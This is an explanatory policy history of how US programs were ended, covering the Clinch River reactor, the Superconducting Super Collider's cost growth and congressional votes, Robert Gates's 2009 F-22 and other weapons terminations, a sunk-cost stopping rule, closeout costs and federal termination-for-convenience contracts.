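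Judging by the timing, the failure of the finance plan best explains why the reactor lost in 1983 after surviving in 1982. The economic case for the reactor had been weak for years, and conservatives and environmentalists were already working together against it. The finance plan was new, and the Congressional Budget Office published its findings on the plan only weeks before the final vote.

Safety may have changed a few votes as well. An aide to a senator who supported the reactor told Sokolski about a film of an Energy Department test in which concrete exploded on contact with liquid sodium, the reactor's coolant. The aide said several supporters changed their votes after hearing about it. This evidence is weak because it comes from one anonymous person and was reported by an opponent of the project. Cochran and colleagues think safety mattered less than economics and the fear that nuclear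 weapons would spread.

The fear of nuclear weapons probably affected the project mainly through Carter. The Senate voted against him when he raised this concern, but his suspension of licensing kept the reactor from being built while its economic case got worse. The AEC had planned to start the plant in 1979. In 1982 the project still consisted of a cleared site and parts, and GAO reported that each month's delay added about $17 million to the cost. The project never reached full construction, when, according to Cohen and Noll's theory, it would have gained many more defenders.

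## Why was the Superconducting Super Collider stopped during construction?

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the Energy Department began building near Waxahachie, Texas, about 30 miles south of Dallas. Two beams of protons would have circled in opposite directions around a 54-mile underground ring, steered by about 10,000 superconducting magnets. They would have collided at an energy of 40 trillion electron volts, more than 20 times what any accelerator could reach at the time. Physicists hoped the collisions would show why particles have mass. The leading theory explained mass by the Higgs boson, a particle that nobody had yet observed. President Reagan approved the project in January 1987.

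The collider was about one-fifth complete when Congress ended it in October 1993. According to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013), workers had dug 17 access shafts and put up 18,600 square meters of buildings, and the project employed about 2,000 people in the area. The Los Angeles Times' *Terminating the Super Collider* gave the tunnel's length as 11 miles, while the American Institute of Physics bulletin *It's Over* (1993) gave almost 15. The project had cost about $2 billion, of which Texas had paid $400 million.

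Clinch River was still a cleared site when it lost its funding, but the collider had reached the stage at which, according to Cohen and Noll's theory, spending should protect a program. In *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (April 1992), GAO likewise told Congress that continued funding became more likely as the investment grew, but two months later the House voted to stop the project.

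### How $4.4 billion became $11 billion

The early estimates come from the Los Angeles Times (1991) and from Raddick's report for the American Physical Society on a later panel of people involved in the project. The other estimates come from *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, the congressional testimony of GAO's energy director, Victor Rezendes (1993).

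| Date | Estimated total cost | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1987 | $4.4 billion | Energy Department, before inflation | Los Angeles Times |
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | Energy Department, with inflation, for completion in 1996 | Rezendes |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | Estimate at the start of construction | Raddick |
| Autumn 1990 | $11.8 billion | One internal Energy Department estimate | Los Angeles Times |
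| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | Energy Department, for completion in 1999 | Rezendes |
| May 1993 | More than $11 billion | GAO | Rezendes |

Much of the rise to $5.9 billion was inflation. Most of the next increase came from widening the opening in the magnets, which added about $2 billion. The designers made this change because new calculations showed that the beams would lose more protons than expected. Wolfgang Panofsky, a senior accelerator physicist, proposed lowering the energy to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars. An advisory panel rejected the proposal in 1990, according to *A bridge too far* (2016) by Michael Riordan, a physicist and the project's main historian.

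The rise from $8.25 billion to $11 billion had different causes. The Energy Department had left about $1.2 billion out of its estimate, including part of the cost of the detectors for recording collisions, some early operating costs, and land and services from Texas. The department said it had always left such items out of its accelerator estimates. In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed spending less each year and finishing three years later than planned, which added at least $1.6 billion in inflation and overheads.

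Those two items account for nearly all of the increase to $11 billion. The figure that opponents quoted therefore included almost nothing for cost overruns, which GAO expected to push it higher. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (February 1993) reported that the main construction contractor was 51% over budget and 19% behind schedule. If this continued, work budgeted at $1.25 billion would cost another $630 million. By June, project officials thought further increases of about $600 million were realistic. Increases of that size would have used up most of the contingency fund with more than 80% of the project still to build.

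The managers could not give Congress a reliable figure for the total cost. The prime contractor, a nonprofit association of research universities, was required to run a system for tracking cost and schedule. It won the contract in January 1989 but gave the system low priority and did not produce the first monthly report until December 1992. The data were still inaccurate six months later. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who supported the collider, remarked in the American Institute of Physics' *Looking Back* (1993) that few members of Congress understood the project, but they could understand "small amounts of money spent on scandalous things".

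### How the House overruled its own negotiators

The vote tallies below come from Voteview, Physics Today's *Victim of House Budget Balancing War, SSC Now Faces Uncertain Fate* (1992), and four bulletins of the American Institute of Physics (AIP): *House Passes SSC Funding Bill* (1992), *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993), *Back from the Precipice* (1993) and *Back to the Precipice* (1993).

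| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June 1989 | House | 330 | 93 | Voteview |
| 10 July 1991 | Senate | 62 | 37 | Voteview |
| 17 June 1992 | House | 181 | 232 | Physics Today |
| 3 August 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 | Voteview |
| 17 September 1992 | House, on the whole energy and water bill | 245 | 143 | AIP |
| 24 June 1993 | House | 150 (141 in Voteview) | 280 | AIP |
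| 30 September 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 | AIP |
| 19 October 1993 | House | 143 | 282 | AIP |

When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, a conference committee with members from both writes the final text. In 1992 the House members of that committee came from the appropriations subcommittee, and none had voted with the House majority to end the collider. They agreed to give the project $517 million, more than their own committee had proposed before the House voted to stop it. The House then had to accept or reject the whole bill, which also funded many other energy and water projects, and it accepted.

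Jim Slattery, a Kansas Democrat, and Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, led the opposition in the House. In August 1993 they and 115 colleagues asked Speaker Thomas Foley for seats on the next conference committee. The American Institute of Physics' *Battle Over SSC in House Heating Up* (1993) reported on 7 October that Foley was expected to refuse, and that all nine House negotiators again supported the collider. The committee gave the project the full $640 million Clinton had requested.

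The House had already sent back another conference bill on 6 October, by 305 votes to 123, because the negotiators had restored money for a rocket motor that the House had voted to end.

On 19 October John Myers, a Republican who supported the collider, tried to avoid a direct vote on it. He moved to send the energy bill back to the committee without saying what should change, and asked the House to end debate so that nobody could amend his motion. The House refused by 264 votes to 159. Slattery then moved to instruct the House negotiators to terminate the collider, and his motion passed by nearly two to one.

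The Senate could have held out, but the Energy Department's stopgap funding was due to expire on 21 October and the bill contained $22 billion for other purposes. Support in the Senate had also weakened, and ten more senators voted against the collider than in 1992. Bennett Johnston, the Louisiana Democrat who led the Senate negotiators, had been the collider's main defender, and contractors planned to build its magnets in his state. After the House vote he said, "The House was wrong, but they have a right to be wrong." On 21 October Slattery and Boehlert joined the conference, and within two hours the committee agreed to spend the $640 million on closing the project instead.

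The Senate approved the final bill on 27 October by 89 votes to 11, according to Vote Smart. Senators were voting on the whole bill, so the result does not mean that most of them had turned against the collider. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 301* shows that they had passed their earlier version, which funded construction, by 89 to 10. Clinch River lost its funding only after the Senate changed its position, but the collider lost its funding four weeks after the Senate had voted to keep it. A majority in one chamber was able to end the project once it was willing to hold up the rest of the bill.

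### Testing the explanations

The House procedure allowed opponents to use their majority to cancel the collider in 1993. It does not explain why the House, which had supported the project by 330 votes to 93 in 1989, turned against it in 1992.

**Cost.** Boehlert called the collider good science but "not affordable science". But Thomas Kirk, a physicist and one of the project's former managers, told Raddick's panel that other large physics projects had doubled in cost and still been completed. "This number, in my judgment, was not what killed the SSC", he said. The timing partly supports him, because the official estimate was $8.25 billion both when the House backed the collider by 87 votes in 1991 and when it voted to end it in June 1992.

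Growing pressure to cut the deficit explains why support collapsed when it did better than cost growth does, though cost growth made the collider easy to attack. Shortly before the 1992 vote, a constitutional amendment to require a balanced budget fell nine votes short in the House. The energy bill was the first spending bill to reach the floor afterwards, and the collider was its most conspicuous item. Leon Panetta, who chaired the House Budget Committee, thought members wanted to show that they could cut the deficit without an amendment. When the journal Science polled members who switched sides between 1992 and 1993, most said they still approved of the collider but felt obliged to attack the deficit (*A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat*, 1993).

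The collider was stopped partly because foreign money fell short. The Energy Department had counted on $1.7 billion from other countries, but by December 1992 it had received about $15 million, and it expected only $400 million by 1999. Japan was the main hope. Riordan found memos from March 1993 in which White House aides advised Clinton not to send Japan's prime minister a letter asking for $1 billion. The National Security Council feared that the request would seem to put the collider above other priorities, such as Japanese aid to Russia.

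Riordan thinks the missing foreign money might have saved the project. That is possible, but the $1.3 billion shortfall was only about 12% of the total cost. In June 1992 the House approved a condition that would have required $650 million in foreign contributions within a year. Members who objected only to the missing money could have settled for this condition, but a majority then voted to end the project the same day.

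**The end of the Cold War.** According to Raddick's summary of the panel, competing with the Soviet Union was no longer a reason for Congress to fund basic research after the Cold War, so scientists needed other justifications. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, between the House's last vote for the collider and its first vote to end it. But Reagan's officials had presented the collider mainly as a way to regain the lead in physics from Europe, and that rivalry had not ended. The space station had also begun as a Cold War project, yet the House kept it by one vote in the same week of June 1993 that it rejected the collider (American Institute of Physics, *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station*, 1993).

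The Energy Department chose Texas as the collider's site in November 1988, ending other states' hopes of hosting it. Seven months later the House still voted for the collider by more than three to one, which suggests that those hopes had not been holding its majority together. The choice of site mattered more when budgets tightened. A spokesman for the collider said it was big enough to be visible but, unlike the space station, did not support enough jobs around the country to outweigh the pressure to cut it. By 1993 Texas had also lost influence in Washington, because President Bush was out of office and Lloyd Bentsen had left the Senate to run the Treasury. Both senators from Texas were now Republicans who attacked Clinton's economic plan.

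**Opposition from other scientists.** Between 1989 and 1991, Philip Anderson of Princeton and other scientists criticized the collider in newspapers and at hearings, partly because they feared it would take money from other research. In 1991 an advisory panel found that if physics budgets fell while construction continued, the national laboratories Fermilab and Brookhaven might lose 9% and 13% of their operating budgets. Few critics said the science was poor, though, and the House still supported the collider in 1991. The criticism probably made it easier for members to vote against the project later without seeming to oppose science.

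The change of president seems to explain only part of the cancellation, since the House had already voted to end the project under Bush, a strong supporter from Texas. Clinton also supported the collider but kept a low profile during the debate, according to American Banker's *Clinton quietly signs measure that delivers death blow to superconducting super collider*. His proposal to build it more slowly raised its cost by more than the entire foreign shortfall. His party was not unusually hostile to the project. The American Institute of Physics' *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) lists 85 Democrats among the 143 members who supported the collider in October 1993, and about a third of each party voted for it.

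Of the 113 new House members who took part in the key 1993 vote, 81 voted against the collider. Many had promised to cut spending and knew little about the project. The new members increased the majority against the collider, but it would still have lost by at least 80 votes if none of the 113 had voted.

The deficit best explains why the House changed its mind, and the conflict with the appropriators best explains why the termination held in 1993. Foreign money and a more active president might have narrowed the margin, but there is little evidence that either would have reversed a vote of 282 to 143.

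### Was it too large for one nation?

Riordan argues that the collider was "just too large and too expensive" for a single nation to build largely on its own. The Reagan administration launched it to restore American leadership in physics, so other countries could join only as junior partners. That goal also influenced the design. Riordan thinks the choice of 40 TeV was mainly political, because a 20 TeV machine would have been too close to what Europe could eventually build.

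He compares the Super Collider with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), built by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The LHC's estimated cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, and its total cost, including labor and in-kind contributions, approached $10 billion. The project continued despite a large cost overrun in 2001 and an accident in 2008 that damaged dozens of magnets. In 2012 physicists used the LHC to discover the Higgs boson while it was running at about half its design energy.

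The LHC survived serious overruns, but it had advantages besides its many sponsors. CERN put it in an existing 27-kilometer tunnel and already employed experienced accelerator builders. Riordan and his co-authors estimate that starting from scratch in Texas, instead of building at Fermilab near Chicago, added about $2 billion to the cost of the American project. CERN's governing council, which represents its member governments, usually decides by consensus, so the LHC faced no annual vote in which one chamber of a legislature could end it. A single comparison cannot show how much of the LHC's survival was due to sharing the cost and how much to these other differences.

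The United States had enough money for the collider. The $640 million requested for 1994 was about 0.04% of federal spending, and Congress kept funding a space station that cost far more. The station had foreign partners, which fits Riordan's argument, but it also supported more jobs in more states. His evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that the collider needed more political support than a few thousand physicists and one main host state could provide. Riordan himself says that physicists had little political capital. In their history *Tunnel Visions*, Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb think that a 20 TeV collider, or a cheaper extension of Fermilab, would probably have survived the budget cuts.

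It is also uncertain whether the United States could ever have hosted an international version of the collider. Herwig Schopper, a former head of CERN, told Raddick's panel that Europe could not take part because it was already committed to its own machines. Joining the European project was the more realistic way for Americans to share the cost, and the Congressional Budget Office had listed it as an option in *Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988). Opponents of the Texas collider also argued for joining. After the collider was canceled, the United States did join, as one of the nonmember countries whose contributions CERN secured before approving the LHC in 1996.

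## How did Robert Gates get his 2009 weapons terminations through Congress?

Congress ended the Clinch River reactor and the Super Collider while the sitting president still supported them. In 2009 the executive branch wanted to stop programs and had to keep Congress from restoring the money. On 6 April Robert Gates, the defense secretary, proposed ending or cutting back many of the Pentagon's largest weapons programs. President Bush had appointed him in 2006, and President Obama had kept him on. Kelly (2009) reported on NPR that many earlier secretaries had tried to kill a weapon, only for Congress to revive it in the final budget negotiations. Dick Cheney, for example, had failed to end the V-22 tiltrotor aircraft.

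### What Gates proposed

The details below come mainly from the June 2009 *Washington Watch* column in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Defense Industry Daily's *Gates Lays Out Key FY 2010 Budget Recommendations*, Jones's *DoD cuts missile defense funding* (2009), and *DoD Terminations List 07.21.2009* (2009), a House list of cuts for 2010. The F-22's cost is the figure Gates gave in July.

| Program | State and cost in 2009 | Proposal |
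|---|---|---|
| F-22 stealth fighter | In production; $65 billion for 187 aircraft | Stop at 187 |
| Future Combat Systems, the Army's modernization program | Vehicles still in design; they made up $87 billion of a $162 billion program | Cancel the vehicles, keep other equipment |
| VH-71 presidential helicopter | Over budget, with five aircraft under construction | Cancel |
| TSAT communications satellites | In development; $761 million on the House list | Cancel |
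| CSAR-X rescue helicopter | About to award a contract; $223 million on the House list | Cancel |
| C-17 cargo jet | In production | Stop at 205 |
| Missile defense | Research and deployment | Cut $1.4 billion, cancel a second aircraft for the Airborne Laser, add no interceptors in Alaska |
| New bomber | Planned for 2018 | Postpone |

The Airborne Laser was a Boeing 747 carrying a chemical laser meant to shoot down missiles from 600 nautical miles away. Gates kept it as a research project. He said he was "completing" the F-22 and C-17 rather than cutting them, and the aircraft already built would stay in service.

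Gates was moving money within a growing budget. The Pentagon's base budget, which excludes war costs, was to rise from about $513 billion to $534 billion. Todd Harrison, a defense analyst, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Gates defuses budget battle* that contractors could lose on one program and gain on another.

### Secrecy and a single announcement

In February 2009 Gates asked everyone in the budget talks to sign a nondisclosure agreement. They promised not to discuss the talks with subordinates, Congress, the press or one another. His spokesman said leaks might discourage a free exchange of ideas (Garamone, 2009, *Gates calls for forthright, collegial budget discussions*). A draft request for $584 billion from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, had already leaked, which made any smaller request look like a cut.

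*Budget Gag Orders Stopped Leaks* (2009) reports that very little leaked in more than three months, although the press did learn of the plan to cancel the Army vehicles. Gates said the agreements let people decide without "looking over our shoulder at contractors and Congress". He made the final decision to cancel the Army vehicles only the weekend before the announcement, over the objections of the Army's leaders. Contractors and legislators therefore had little time to organize.

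The Pentagon normally keeps its budget private until the president has approved it. Gates announced his decisions as "recommendations" a month before the budget reached Congress, just as members were leaving for a two-week recess. He wanted to present all the changes together "so that the range of it would have some impact". The package showed each service chief that the others were losing programs too. James Kitfield, a defense reporter, said on PBS's *Gates announces sweeping changes, cuts in defense budget* that he had expected a fight over the F-22 but was surprised by the scope of the rest.

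Combining the terminations in one package could have backfired if supporters of different programs had agreed to vote for one another's programs, but they were slow to try. The Los Angeles Times found lobbyists and lawmakers unusually quiet in April, partly because members of Congress were scattered around the country and could not easily coordinate. Favorable press coverage also helped Gates. John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary who admired Gates, worried that anyone who questioned Gates now seemed "parochial and self-serving".

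The quiet lasted about two months, until the armed services committees of both chambers added money for more F-22s in June. The secrecy and the package therefore cannot by themselves explain why production ended.

### How the Air Force came to accept the F-22 decision

In 2008 Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne and Chief of Staff General Michael Moseley were still pressing for more F-22s against Gates's wishes. Wynne later said, "We were winning in Congress." Gates fired both men that June. In his memoir he says the only reason was a report on the mishandling of nuclear weapons and parts. Air Force Magazine's *Gates versus the Air Force* (2014) argues that the real cause was the F-22. The magazine generally takes the service's side, and Gates's motive is hard to establish, but the firings removed the F-22's two most important defenders inside the Pentagon.

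Their successors, Michael Donley and General Norton Schwartz, did not accept the cap immediately. In February 2009 Schwartz said months of analysis supported 243 aircraft. A week after Gates's announcement, Schwartz and Donley wrote in the Washington Post that "the time has come to move on". Schwartz still called 243 the military requirement, but said the Air Force could not afford it alongside its other needs. Donley said restoring the F-22 would have meant finding more than $13 billion.

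On 21 April the chief financial officer of Lockheed Martin, which made the F-22, said the company would stop lobbying for the plane because Gates and the Air Force were "completely aligned". Lockheed also had less to lose than most contractors in its position, since it made the F-35, the newer fighter that Gates offered as the replacement. The Pentagon planned to buy roughly 500 F-35s over five years and more than 2,400 in all. Gates made a similar offer to the Army, promising to pay for new vehicle designs.

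### The Senate vote on the F-22

The House committee had added $369 million for parts, as a down payment on 12 F-22s to be built in 2011. The full House passed the defense authorization bill by 389 votes to 22 on 25 June, but the vote was on the whole bill. John Murtha, who chaired the House subcommittee on defense appropriations, wanted more F-22s but doubted that a majority of the House did.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further and added $1.75 billion for seven F-22s, over the objections of its Democratic chairman, Carl Levin, and its senior Republican, John McCain. It took the money from military pay, operations and other accounts. Levin and McCain proposed an amendment to remove the aircraft and return the money, including $400 million for personnel. The committee's cuts helped Levin, who could tell senators that the F-22s came at the expense of troops and readiness (Congressional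 Record, 2009).

When support looked weak, Levin withdrew the amendment to gain time. The administration used the following week to lobby:

- On 13 July Obama wrote that he would veto a bill that paid for more F-22s. Gates and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Michael Mullen, sent a letter of their own.
- On 16 July Gates attacked the program in a speech in Obama's home city, Chicago. He mocked a retired general's suggestion that F-22s could be used against Somali pirates.
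- Vice President Joe Biden, a senator for 36 years, called on undecided former colleagues in the last hours before the vote.

Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican who led the defense of the F-22, said he had never seen a White House lobby like this. His ally Christopher Dodd, a Democrat from Connecticut, where Pratt & Whitney built the engines, said about 95,000 direct and indirect jobs were at stake over a fraction of 1% of the bill. By his figures, Pratt & Whitney's output of fighter engines would fall from 67 in 2010 to 43 in 2011, and he did not think the F-35 would fill the gap in time.

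The Senate adopted the amendment on 21 July by 58 votes to 40. Murtha said the vote had "ended the debate" and offered to move the House's money to spare parts and engines. His Senate counterpart, Daniel Inouye, also gave way. Both could have kept fighting in the House-Senate negotiations, which is how the Super Collider's supporters had saved it in 1992.

Before the vote, Neil Abercrombie, a House subcommittee chairman, predicted that Congress would override a veto "in a nanosecond". He thought the public would not accept a president blocking a defense bill in wartime over a few planes. Obama never had to veto the bill, so the prediction was not tested. In Government Executive's *Fighter Fight*, the aircraft analyst Richard Aboulafia said the dispute had become less about the aircraft than about "who is in the driver's seat for the defense budget".

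### The missing studies

Opponents of the cap asked for the analysis behind the number 187, and the Pentagon never produced a convincing one. General John Corley, who ran the command responsible for the Air Force's fighters, told Chambliss in June that a fleet of 187 would put the national military strategy at "high risk". He knew of no study showing that 187 were enough, and thought 250 would reduce the risk to moderate.

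In July General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that a study supported the decision. Chambliss told the Senate that Cartwright's testimony was being corrected. The Pentagon's spokesman called the material two "work products" and "not so much a study". *Washington Watch* (2009), Air & Space Forces Magazine's August column, went further and reported that Cartwright had to retract his claim and admit that nobody had done such studies.

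Obama's letter cited several analyses behind a December 2004 decision to stop at 183 F-22s. Chambliss replied that the Pentagon had set that figure in a budget exercise without consulting the Air Force. He said that only one of at least ten studies over a decade had recommended 183, and that it assumed a fixed budget and a single enemy. Even Representative Joe Sestak, a critic of the F-22, complained that Gates had not explained the strategy behind his cuts.

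The critics had the stronger argument, but it did not change the result. Gates could answer that the country had to choose between more F-22s and other things it needed, and that China would have no comparable fighters for years. Senators could accept that without a study of how many F-22s the country should have. Opponents of the Clinch River reactor had relied on outside cost estimates for much of their case. Gates needed less outside evidence because the officials who would normally have defended the F-22 had told Congress they did not want more of them.

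### What Congress kept

Congress overruled Gates on some other programs, and the results closely match the strength of the administration's threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense*, a report on that year's spending laws, documents the threats and most of the outcomes below.

| Program | The administration's position | Final result for 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| F-22 | Obama would veto the bill | No more aircraft |
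| VH-71 helicopter | Senior advisers would recommend a veto if the bill paid for more purchases | $100 million to salvage some of the technology |
| Alternate F-35 engine | Senior advisers would recommend a veto if it "seriously disrupted" the F-35 | $465 million to continue |
| C-17 | Gates "strongly objects", with no veto threat | Ten more aircraft |

The Washington Times (2009) put the cost of the C-17s at $2.5 billion, while the Congressional Research Service put it at $1.5 billion. The higher figure is more plausible because the House had priced three of the aircraft at $674 million.

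The alternate engine was a second design for the F-35, built by General Electric and Rolls-Royce in case Pratt & Whitney's had problems. The Pentagon had been trying to stop paying for it since 2007. In 2009 the Senate voted to end it, but negotiators for the two chambers restored it. They got around the veto threat by adding money for the engine instead of taking it from the F-35, which a House aide said meant they were not "disrupting" the main program. The Pentagon's spokesman agreed that the bill crossed no "red lines". The contractors said the engine was about 70% complete and that the new money would take it to 85%, which gave its supporters a stronger sunk-cost argument for the next year.

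In his next budget, Obama again asked Congress to end the engine. It survived until 2011, when the House voted to remove its funding and the Pentagon terminated the contract.

The pattern suggests that an unconditional veto threat was more useful than a vague one, but it doesn't prove this, because the administration may have made its firmest threat where it already expected to win. The F-22 also differed from the engine in that House appropriators chose to respect a full Senate vote on it.

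### How much did Gates cut?

In a farewell speech in May 2011, Gates said that over two years the Pentagon had cancelled, capped or ended more than 30 programs, which would have cost more than $300 billion to complete. HuffPost's *Did Robert Gates Terminate 30 DOD Programs* compares this claim with the Pentagon's reports on major programs. The reports listed 91 programs in September 2008, with a projected cost of $1,648 billion. The number fell to 87 at the end of 2009 but rose to 95 a year later, with a projected cost of $1,720 billion.

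These figures show that the Pentagon's total commitments kept growing, which is consistent with real terminations because new programs can start while others end. Gates's $300 billion is an estimate of future spending avoided, and the Pentagon still had to pay for replacements such as the Army's new vehicles.

In *The President's FY 2011 Terminations, Reductions, and Savings* (2010), the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, tracked the cuts Obama proposed across the government for 2010. It could measure the outcome of 72. Congress made 23 in full, made 17 partly or with conditions, rejected 21, and gave the remaining 11 programs more money. But Obama won nearly two-thirds of the savings he asked for by dollar value. Most of those savings came from defense, including $2.9 billion from the F-22.

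The Washington Times (2010) compared this with the record of President Bush, who got 40% of his proposed cuts through Congress for 2006 and less than 15% for each of the next two years. Party control probably helped Obama, but Bush's party still held Congress when his success rate fell. Brian Riedl of the Heritage Foundation thought Obama had chosen his targets well, because a Democratic Congress was more willing to cut defense than domestic programs.

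### Later judgments of the F-22 decision

Air Force commanders have continued to say the F-22 fleet is too small. In 2014 Air Force Magazine reported that leaders of Air Combat Command, which Corley had led, called the fleet's size "pitiful". In his memoir, Gates defends the decision by arguing that the F-22 had no role in Iraq or Afghanistan, and that in a war with China its bases in Japan and elsewhere would be destroyed. He also notes that his predecessors had already made most of the cuts from the original plan for 750 aircraft.

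In April 2009 Gates expected Russia to have a comparable fighter in service by about 2016 and China by about 2020. Russia's Su-57 did not reach regular units until around the end of 2020, but China's J-20 entered service in 2017, about three years earlier than he expected.

Reversing the decision proved too expensive. In 2017 the Air Force estimated that building 194 more F-22s would cost about $50 billion, and it did not pursue the idea. By 2022 it was asking to retire about 30 of its oldest F-22s because it considered them too costly to upgrade for combat, but Congress refused.

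## What does stopping a program cost, and what does the contract allow?

The decision whether to cancel the alternate F-35 engine should depend on what the finished program would be worth and what the government would still have to pay, either to finish or to stop. Being 70% complete is not in itself a reason to continue, though supporters could argue that stopping at that point would be wasteful.

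### A rule for stopping

Let B be the benefit of the finished program after running costs, C the cost to complete it, T the closeout cost, and S the sunk cost.

- If the government finishes, it ends up with B − C − S.
- If it stops, it ends up with −T − S.

S appears on both sides, so it cancels out. Finishing is better only if B − C > −T, which means **B > C − T**. The closeout cost, T, strengthens the case for finishing because a government that finishes does not have to pay it.

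Past spending matters only if it has reduced the cost to complete. In a well-run program, each year's work lowers that cost, so the case for finishing gets stronger. At Clinch River, the cost to complete rose instead. When it stood at about $2.2 billion, GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981) put the cost of stopping that September at $248 million to $422 million. Finishing the reactor was therefore justified only if it would be worth at least the difference, $1.8 billion to $2 billion.

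In October 1983 The Christian Science Monitor's *Scotched breeder reactor is costly project to close* reported that the Senate had refused $1.5 billion to complete the Clinch River reactor and that closing it would cost at least $175 million. On those figures, finishing the reactor was justified only if it would be worth about $1.3 billion, the difference between the two costs. But the $1.5 billion left out $1 billion of government-guaranteed money that the Energy Department hoped to raise from investors. GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) included that money, which raises the threshold to about $2.3 billion, so two more years of spending had brought the project no closer to being worth finishing.

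About $9 billion of the Super Collider's estimated $11 billion cost was still to be spent, and Congress voted $640 million to close the project. Finishing it made sense only if the results were worth more than the difference, about $8.4 billion. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Lessons Learned from the Superconducting Super Collider Project* (1996) cited unofficial estimates that put the total cost at more than $13 billion, which would raise the threshold above $10 billion.

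The rule does not determine what the Higgs boson is worth, so people who disagree about B will still disagree about whether to stop. B should also include the value of keeping an option open. GAO warned in 1981 that restarting the breeder program after a termination could take many years and leave the country buying reactors from abroad. The rule does exclude popular arguments based on sunk costs. Senator Johnston made one when he complained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*, that "the country loses its nerve" after ten years, three presidents and $2 billion.

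### What closing the programs cost

| Program and date of estimate | Estimated closeout cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Clinch River, May 1979 | $152 million to $350 million | GAO |
| Clinch River, May 1981 | $248 million to $422 million | GAO |
| Clinch River, October 1983 | At least $175 million | The Christian Science Monitor |
| Super Collider, October 1993 | About $1.1 billion, including a settlement with Texas | GAO |
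| Super Collider, February 1994 | $695 million, without Texas | GAO |
| Super Collider, March 1994 | $568 million, without Texas | GAO |

The 1981 estimate of the cost of canceling Clinch River left out possible lawsuits by the utilities, which had relied on the government's promise to use its best efforts to build the plant.

GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994) divided the $568 million for terminating the collider into $173 million for closing subcontracts, $78 million for severance, $25 million for restoring the site and $292 million for other costs, including administration, security and a reserve. The estimate for restoring the site had fallen by $85 million in a month, partly because consultants advised letting the tunnel fill with water instead of refilling it with earth.

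The department had to settle 1,278 subcontracts. The inspector general found that the laboratory had no ready record of how many it had signed or what it had spent on them, so the department could not work out its total liability. By February 1994 it had ended all but two. One of these, worth $3.1 million, needed another $544,000 of work to finish but would have cost about $632,000 to settle. Finishing was therefore about $88,000 cheaper, even if nobody ever used the part. Closing costs can make finishing cheaper than cancelling when work is nearly done, but for the collider as a whole they were small compared with the $9 billion still to be spent.

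When Congress ended the Superconducting Super Collider, it allowed dismissed workers up to 90 days' pay, according to AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993). The Department of Energy settled on 60 days' pay, a $15,000 allowance and continued insurance, or about $30,000 for each of 2,595 people. Congressional negotiators wrote the pay provision after the House had voted to end the project, so compensation does not explain the vote.

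Texas claimed a refund of $539 million. American Banker's *Texas to get $720 million from U.S. under settlement accord for collider* valued the eventual settlement at $145 million in cash, a $65 million grant, and $510 million in land, buildings and equipment. The property had already been paid for, and much of it had little use without a collider, so the settlement required far less than $720 million in new federal spending.

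Closing the collider cost less than officials had feared. Counting money left over from 1993, the Department of Energy had $735 million for the work. It asked for another $180 million for 1995, which GAO considered unjustified, and Congress provided none of it. In its *FY 1996 Congressional Budget Request*, the department expected the existing money to cover both the closeout and the Texas settlement. Two years later it asked to move $15 million of uncommitted closing money to other work. The federal government therefore probably spent no more than about $720 million in cash on the closure.

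Congress redirected a full year's construction money to closing the collider, so members who voted to cancel it to cut the deficit saved nothing in the first year. DeLeon counts such upfront costs among the obstacles to ending a program, but they did not stop Congress from ending this one.

### Ending a contract for convenience

In most commercial contracts, a buyer who cancels without good cause owes the seller the profit it would have made. The US government has reserved the right to cancel more cheaply, which is called termination for convenience. This began with war contracts, because an army no longer needs the shells it has ordered once the fighting stops. In the 1870s the Supreme Court upheld the Navy's power to suspend a contract for steam machinery and settle with the maker. Congress gave the president power to cancel war contracts in 1917, and passed a law in 1944 to settle the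 huge number of contracts that would end with the Second World War. The military later added the right to its peacetime contracts, and civilian agencies followed.

The standard wording for fixed-price contracts is clause 52.249-2, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012). An official called the contracting officer can use it whenever he decides that ending the work is in the government's interest. The process has four main steps:

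1. The contracting officer sends a notice stating what work must end and when.
2. The contractor stops that work, places no new orders for it and ends the related subcontracts. If told to, it hands over unfinished parts, plans and drawings.
3. The contractor lists its leftover materials within 120 days and submits a settlement proposal within a year.
4. The two sides agree on a payment. If they cannot, the contracting officer sets the amount, and the contractor can usually appeal.

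The government pays the contract price for finished items it has accepted. For unfinished work, it pays the contractor's costs, a reasonable profit on work done, the cost of settling with subcontractors, and the expense of preparing the claim. It does not pay the profit the contractor expected on work it never did. Apart from the expense of settling, the total cannot exceed the contract price. If the contractor would have lost money completing the contract, it gets no profit and bears a share of that loss.

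Suppose the government ends a $100 million contract before accepting any finished items. The contractor has spent $40 million, owes its subcontractors $5 million and needs $1 million to prepare its claim. It has received $30 million in progress payments. In the first column below, the whole job would have cost $90 million, and the contracting officer allows a 10% profit on the $40 million. In the second, the job would have cost $125 million, so the contract price would cover only 80% of the costs.

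| $ million | Profitable contract | Loss-making contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of work done | 40 | 40 |
| Subcontractor settlements | 5 | 5 |
| Profit on work done | 4 | 0 |
| Reduction for expected loss (20% of 45) | 0 | −9 |
| Cost of preparing the claim | 1 | 1 |
| **Total settlement** | **50** | **37** |
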